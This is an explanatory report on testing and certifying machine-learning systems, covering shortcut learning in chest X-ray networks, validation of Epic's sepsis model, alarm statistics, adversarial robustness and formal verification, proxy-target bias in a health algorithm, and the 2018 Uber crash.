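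A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. The AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and in about 73 per cent of the pairs in the combined data, the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gets all those pairs right without any information about the lungs, and it gave an AUC of 0.861.

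A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It used clues such as the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

They then tested whether the pneumonia network exploits such clues. They built new data sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A certifier who saw only the scores from the training hospitals would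 have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain. Only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. In two of the study's five comparisons, the network did not do significantly worse at an outside hospital. The Mount Sinai labels were also based on more liberal criteria for pneumonia than the others. The experiment with controlled rates is stronger evidence because it changed one thing at a time.

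Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart without error in more than 6,000 cases. The two departments also had different pneumonia rates. Testing at outside hospitals can't expose a shortcut that exists everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube rather than the collapsed lung. It could score well at every hospital in the country and still miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

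### When conditions change

Even a network that has learned a sensible rule can fail when the inputs change. One cause is training data that leave out some of the conditions in which the network will operate. The National Academies committee describes racing drones that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Once the track changed a little, human champions beat them easily.

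Engineers can fill some gaps in the test data with simulated scenes, provided the network makes the same mistakes on them as on real ones. They can check this by comparing the network's answers on real and simulated versions of the same scene. But they have no real version to compare for accidents that are too dangerous to stage, which are the main reason for using a simulator.

A third possibility is that the same kinds of case occur in use as in the test, but in different proportions. A network that makes more errors on rare cases does worse where those cases are common, as the car that fails only in heavy rain would in a rainy region. The National Academies committee reports that this often happens when a system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital that treats, for example, mostly military veterans or rural patients. A tester who knows the error rate for each kind of case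 can calculate the effect of a new mix in advance. This isn't possible for a coverage gap, because the tester has no error rate for the missing cases.

Conditions can also drift at a single site as equipment, patients and treatments change. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that recognised COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022. The drop looks like drift, although the two collection periods overlap. A lucky division of the first set into training and test images could also have raised the earlier score, so the researchers divided that set again in 200 different ways to see how much the score depended on the split.

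### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network but is also fitted to data. It was fitted to 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

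In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of Epic's sepsis model. They compared its scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, in which 2,552 patients developed sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alarm threshold in the study, the model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised alarms for 6,971 patients, of whom only about 12 per cent had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Of the patients with sepsis it identified, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

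Much of the gap arises because Epic and Singh's team defined success differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Epic's measure was easier to predict and less useful to know, though Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

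Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies of the first version, the lowest of which is worse than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, which is the effect of a changed case mix.

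Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems that had all tuned it. The new version performed better than the first at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

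To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each site's alarm threshold so that 60 per cent of sepsis cases triggered an alarm. This share is called the sensitivity.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
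| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on such early scores. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there.

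A model's test result also depends on whether researchers score it once per patient or hour by hour. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version without local tuning in three hospitals near Boston. Following common practice, they first took one score per patient: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alarms for each correct one. But this method requires knowing when sepsis began, which a doctor at the bedside doesn't know. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in their tuned models, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

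Even the definition of sepsis changes the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained second version of the model on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions they used, although the patients and the model's scores were the same. The AUC also depended on which patients were included. Under the second definition, it was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Sepsis was very rare in these visits, and most of them are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift, but their study period was less than six months.

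### Why the share of correct alarms depends on the population

A regulator might want to require that a minimum share of a detector's alarms be correct. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of ill people (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95 per cent of healthy people (its specificity). In a group of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 10 per cent, it raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 ill people and 45 of the 900 healthy people. Of these 135 alarms, 90 are correct, or 67 per cent.

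At a prevalence of 1 per cent, only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, and 9 of them trigger an alarm. The 990 healthy people produce about 50 false alarms, so about 15 per cent of alarms are correct. In general, for sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π,

share of correct alarms = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

If a rule required at least half of all alarms to be correct, this detector would pass only where the prevalence was above 5.3 per cent. A maker could therefore pass by adding sick people to the test group, without improving the detector. To keep 67 per cent of alarms correct at a prevalence of 1 per cent, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5 per cent, which means roughly a tenth as many false alarms per healthy person as it gives now.

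The pneumonia network is an extreme example. When Zech and colleagues set its threshold at each hospital to catch 95 per cent of cases, 49 per cent of its alarms were correct at Mount Sinai but only 1.5 per cent at NIH. Most of the difference comes from the lower prevalence of pneumonia at NIH. The network's specificity was also lower there, but with Mount Sinai's specificity and NIH's prevalence, the formula still gives only about 2 per cent.

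Sensitivity and specificity, which a standard could limit instead, vary with the patients, although the formula treats them as fixed properties of the detector. Using one threshold for everyone, Tuttle and colleagues measured a specificity of 99 per cent in patients under 34 and 68 per cent in those over 69. Sensitivity was 35 per cent in the younger group and 67 per cent in the older one. Sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients, but a smaller share of their alarms was correct (14 per cent against 23 per cent). A limit on any of these measures has to name the population, the threshold and the definition of a case.

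### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a system could recognise inputs unlike its training data, it could hand control to a person or stop safely. The National Academies committee therefore wants each learned component to have a novelty detector, and the whole system to have a detector that recognises when it leaves its operating domain.

A network condenses an image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before it produces an answer. A novelty detector compares this list with those of known objects and raises an alarm if the list differs enough from all of them. The method fails if the unfamiliar feature doesn't change the list. Training makes a network represent only what its task requires, which is why the committee calls deep learning systems "lazy". If engineers train a network to tell cars from lorries using only pictures of upright vehicles, it may represent length and height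 but not orientation. An overturned lorry could then get nearly the same numbers as an upright one, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

Engineers can also train several copies of a network with different seeds and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Measurements by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this would help. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, but on only about 25 per cent of standard images from the same categories. But if all the copies have learned the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answer and there will be no warning.

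False alarms are a further difficulty, for the same reason as in medicine. If a novelty detector has 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, and one input in 10,000 is novel, only about one alarm in 560 is correct. A car that braked at every alarm would brake for about one input in twenty. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the detector misses more novel inputs.

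Testing a novelty detector is harder than testing an ordinary detector because the testers need examples of things nobody has thought of. The committee calls collecting such examples paradoxical, since engineers who obtain a novel input usually train on it, and then it is no longer novel. In practice, testers can keep some known oddities out of training and count how many the detector finds. They can also plot how this number changes as the network trains on more kinds of oddity, and extend the curve. Both estimates assume that the known oddities are representative of future ones. The committee states that nobody can test this assumption before deployment, so a detector that finds every kangaroo in the test set may still miss a mattress in the road.

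The committee considers it easier to evaluate the detector that recognises when the system is leaving its operating domain. Engineers know what the domain is, so they can collect examples of conditions that mark an exit from it, such as dusk, fog and a motorway exit, and have an independent team collect the test data. The estimate of the detector's reliability, too, depends on those examples being representative.

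When a detector finds something new, the committee expects engineers to collect more data and retrain the network. Retraining closes the gap, but the new version needs to be tested again.

### What a standard can ask for

A standard can require stress tests on the exact network the maker will sell, with separate results for each relevant subgroup and site. It can't rely on one official stress test, because D'Amour and colleagues found that success on one is weak evidence of success on another. They suggest good practice for building tests to suit each application, rather than a fixed set of benchmarks. This part of the standard would then be a process standard, requiring the maker to explain which changes the product must tolerate and show a test for each. A regulator could also ask for several copies trained with different seeds. If their stress scores vary widely, the data have not determined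 the behaviour being tested, and the maker needs to add data or constraints.

Some of these tests need no new labels. Testers can change one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the background of a photograph or the timestamp on a blood test, and count how many answers change. This can expose a shortcut even if the model using it would pass a test at every hospital.

Local validation tests a product on data from the place where people will use it. Wong and colleagues recommend it for every hospital that adopts the sepsis model, and note that health systems commonly install such tools without it. Dutta and colleagues did it by running the model for months, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians, before deciding whether to use it. Small sites will struggle to validate a model this way. The two smallest hospitals in that study together had 19 sepsis cases under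 the strictest definition. If a model caught 12 of the 19, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Such hospitals would have to pool their data with similar hospitals or accept a very rough estimate.

The declared operating domain should be specific enough that a user can notice when a case falls outside it. For the sepsis model, "adult inpatients" is too broad. A useful declaration would state that scores from the first hour are unreliable without a blood count and specify which definition of sepsis the accuracy figures use.

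Monitoring can detect drift and coverage gaps that earlier tests missed, but the product can distort the data used to judge it. A sepsis alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. Some alarms could therefore help create the cases that appear to confirm them. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch to the new version. Hospitals can also track the mix of patients and the number of alarms without waiting for a diagnosis. A change in either is a reason to repeat the local validation.

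Makers can run the stress tests and write the declaration, but only the hospital has the patients and records that local validation and monitoring require. A standard that binds only makers would leave out the checks that exposed the sepsis model's weaknesses.

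## Adversarial inputs and the limits of mathematical proof

The failures described so far happen by chance. An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail. Statistical claims about rare failures assume that each input appears as often as usual, so they do not cover adversarial inputs. If a detector fails on one image in a billion, random tests will probably never include that image, but an attacker who finds it can present it repeatedly.

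Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that even the most accurate neural networks lack robustness, the property that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Their main example was changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

### How tiny changes add up

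The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of one colour at one pixel, from 0 to 1, and the classifier answers "pedestrian" if s is above zero. Suppose an attacker may change each xᵢ by at most ε. The attacker lowers xᵢ where the weight is positive and raises it where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes s down. The total drop is

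ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Changing one value by ε moves s by only 0.00004, but changing every value in the direction that lowers s reduces it by 5.9, enough to turn a score of 5 into a "no". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move s by about 0.015. A classifier can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

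Deep networks are not linear, but over small changes they often behave almost as if they were. To attack one, researchers use the same calculus as in training. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, in several small steps that together never exceed ε. The main defence, adversarial training, applies such an attack to every training image and then trains on the altered version:

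minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training finds the change to each image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to withstand it. With the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as normal, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

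Attacks also work on physical objects. The National Academies committee notes that stickers and other physical modifications have fooled vision systems. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a network that withstands faint changes across the whole image may still fail on it.

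### The RobustBench record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range. The best networks classify almost every CIFAR-10 image correctly without an attack, but the National Academies committee puts the best accuracy under attack at not much above 70 per cent. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71 to 74 per cent with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images.

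The researchers also trained networks of many sizes on data sets of different size and quality. Extrapolating from the results, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent, and that matching people with current methods would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years. In a small study, people also scored about 90 per cent on the attacked images. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer saw a horse in a picture of a horse. The test assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows, which is sometimes false.

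A score of 74 per cent is also an upper limit on the network's true robustness. It is the share of images on which a fixed set of four attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit attacks designed against a particular defence.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Unlike an attack, it can cover every permitted change at once. The property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For an image x with correct label y, robustness means:

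for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f_y(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j

where f_j is the network's score for label j. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an x′ within the permitted range that gets a different label. It either finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time. If none exists, the network has a certificate for that image and that ε. The certificate involves no probabilities, but it doesn't cover the next photograph of the same pedestrian.

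Most verifiers work by calculating bounds. Networks commonly consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output, which is the sum of two ReLUs, never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a limit of 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second ReLU is zero and the output is at most 1. If b is larger, the first ReLU is zero and the output is again at most 1, which completes the proof.

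In a larger network, each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases. With 300 undecided units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of these by computing tighter bounds, which settle many units without splitting them into cases.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. It delays splitting into cases as long as possible. They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one, or showing that none exists, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

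The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, into a question about a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of ones and zeros makes all such units output 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier.

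The Reluplex team applied their tool to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype uses 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. One property the team checked is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

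Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verifiers that includes the same 186 checks. Three tools completed all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They found that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47, where the prototype networks do not behave as specified.

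### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues (2019) developed randomised smoothing, a method that gives guarantees for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise on each value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, then no change to the image shorter than

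R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The method works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered version, so the probability of an answer can't differ much between the two.

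With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 2.7/255. A sticker that changes 100 pixels by half the brightness range produces a change with an L2 length of 8.7, far outside the radius.

The certificate is probabilistic because p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is 0.62. With 100,000 copies the radius grows only to 0.95. To obtain such a certificate while driving, a car would have to run its network at least a thousand times on each camera image. The guarantee is still stronger than the RoMA tool's, which estimates how often random alterations cause errors. Smoothing guarantees that no alteration within the radius changes the answer, even one chosen by an attacker, apart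 from the small chance that the sample was misleading.

### The cost of computation

The table shows how the winner of the 2026 contest, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, did on four sets of networks.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
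| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Larger photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the contest, as it had been the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that earlier contest. The National Academies committee wrote that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The 18 proofs out of 18 on VGG16 are limited evidence against this, because some of them concern changes to a single pixel and so show little about realistic disturbances. The vision transformers in the contest, which use the architecture behind many current large models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers had cut them down to make verification possible. They classified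 about 60 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The traffic-sign networks show that high ordinary accuracy is no protection. The best of them recognised 96 per cent of German test signs, yet the tools proved nothing about any of the three networks and found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions. (The evidence is narrow, since the questions concern only nine images, each with five sizes of change.)

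Ladner and colleagues also describe networks trained to make proofs possible. For a change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one of them classified 57 per cent of ordinary images correctly and had certificates for 35 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3 per cent of images, so more computing power would hardly improve the result. Computing time mattered more for a wider network and a change of 2/255. After 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier had certified 60 per cent of the images and had reached no result on 14 per cent, so the network's true robustness could be anywhere from 60 to 75 per cent.

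Verifiers also contain bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Verifiers' proofs can be very long, but the algorithms in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) shorten them by 37 to 82 per cent.

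Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof with a very small margin may therefore not hold on the chip used in the product.

### No formal definition of a pedestrian

Even a computer with unlimited power could not prove that a network detects pedestrians, because nobody can state that property mathematically. The robustness property can be stated because it starts from a photograph that a person has labelled and requires only that very similar images get the same label. A classifier that answers "pedestrian" to every image therefore meets the requirement on every photograph of a pedestrian, although it fails the requirement on all others.

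The alterations that researchers can define precisely are often very different from those that matter on a road. One set of networks in the contest recognises objects in a room while the camera moves. The tools proved 93 of 100 properties of these networks, but only for tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some researchers use a second network in place of the missing definition. In one contest task, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its designers attached a generator, a network that draws the runway view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then cover every image the generator can draw for a range of positions, and several tools proved 59 of the 60 properties. These proofs are much closer to a useful safety claim than proofs that cover only limited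 pixel changes. However, they apply to generated images, so engineers still have to test whether real cameras produce similar ones in rain or low sun.

In slides published by the Topos Institute (2025), Matthew Daggitt, who develops a language for writing such specifications, divides the proof for a whole system into parts. One part covers the environment, another the conversion between real quantities and the network's inputs and outputs, and a third the network itself. The conversion is little more than a change of units for the collision-avoidance networks, but for a camera it would require a mathematical description of how every possible street scene turns into pixels. Daggitt also notes that networks have no meaningful subcomponents, so engineers cannot divide the third part further.

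### The case for AI-written proofs

People who expect proof to become practical can point to fast progress. The aircraft checks that once took days now take less than two minutes. In two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 contest. It settled 3,108 questions, compared with the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. If AI systems also write the proofs, users need not trust those systems, because a small program can check every step.

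The physicist Max Tegmark proposes a more radical change in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. Developers would use powerful networks to learn new algorithms, but would not deploy the networks themselves. An AI system would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software with a proof of correctness. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way. This approach could greatly reduce the computation needed for verification, since a program designed for proof can be far easier to verify than a network.

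Critics reply that the main difficulty is writing the specification. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so an extracted pedestrian detector would still need a statement of what it should detect. If that statement were "give the same answers as the original network", the proven program would repeat all the network's mistakes. An AI system could draft a better definition, but people would have to check it against their own idea of a pedestrian, using examples and tests.

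This reply is convincing for perception but much less so for control. Engineers can specify the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead, given the measured speeds and positions, and proofs that AI could write with little effort would be very valuable there. Daggitt (2025) writes in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* that existing algorithms have made impressive progress on linear specifications for small and medium-sized networks, but that using them in practice has been harder than expected, partly because they are difficult to combine with other reasoning tools.

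### What a robustness standard can require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is an international standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its second part covers formal methods. BSI, the British standards body, issued this part for comment as *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), and the final version followed in 2023. It is a process standard, or in the words of its title, a "methodology for the use of formal methods". It can help a maker choose and carry out a proof, but a regulator who wants a pass mark still has to decide which alterations matter, how large they may be and what share of cases the maker must prove.

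A regulator could require the maker to state the property mathematically, name the exact version of the network and list the images used. The maker would report how many cases were proved, how many had counterexamples and how many remained undecided, with undecided cases counted as failures. The proofs should allow for rounding on the product's hardware, and an independent checker could confirm them. For a controller with a few measurable inputs, the regulator could require a proof for the whole operating domain.

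For camera systems, a high pass mark could do harm. If a standard required certificates for 90 per cent of images at 8/255, all the CIFAR-10 networks in the contest would fail. A lower mark of 35 per cent would admit a network that misclassifies 43 per cent of ordinary images. A robustness requirement therefore also needs a minimum accuracy on ordinary images. If the maker has to measure that accuracy on images with and without pedestrians, the minimum also excludes a detector that labels everything a pedestrian.

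Most certificates don't cover stickers and other visible alterations, so the standard also has to require attack tests, using physical objects where an attacker could reach them. Testers should design the attacks for each product and repeat the tests after every update and whenever researchers publish a stronger attack method.

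## How well-intentioned designs cause harm

In the failures described so far, a model gives a wrong answer. Harm can also come from a system that does what its designers intended. Verification can't detect this kind of harm, because the mistake is in the specification.

### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

Engineers often want a model to predict something that is hard to measure. They then train it to predict a proxy target, a quantity that is easier to measure and usually rises and falls with the real aim. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

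The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance records, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. Cost was a reasonable target, since sicker people usually receive more care, insurers record every payment, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

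The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. Yet their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty, lack of transport and distrust of doctors can still keep people from getting care they need, which lowers their costs and therefore their scores.

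To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, the researchers also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

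| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness raised the Black share from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. This increase is a better guide than the simulation to what a maker could achieve by retraining. Even a count of diagnosed conditions is a proxy for illness, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

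The original algorithm would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because such a test compares predictions with the target, which was cost. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. A regulator who demanded equally accurate predictions for both races would have found almost nothing wrong, because the fault showed only when someone compared the scores with how ill the patients were. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, but it too measured how well they predicted cost. A better cost model would not have helped, since an accurate prediction of spending reproduces the gap in spending.

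Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health and cost. Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same scores, but the gap was 84 per cent smaller.

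### Braking held back to avoid false alarms

Designers with the right aim can also add a safeguard that does harm. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Academies committee presents the crash as a perception error, in which the software repeatedly reclassified what it had detected and so braked late. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, shows that several design decisions made the error much more dangerous.

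The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's designers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless the software consistently identified them as pedestrians.

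The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard and the safety driver (who was looking at her phone) had a chance to take over. The delay was meant to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist. This concern was reasonable, because Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the figures don't show how many of these followed needless braking. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing hard braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development.

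After that second, another rule allowed the car to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds is that it would have hit her at about 18 mph if it had braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had responded at once. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the estimated impact speed is between 30 and 35 mph.

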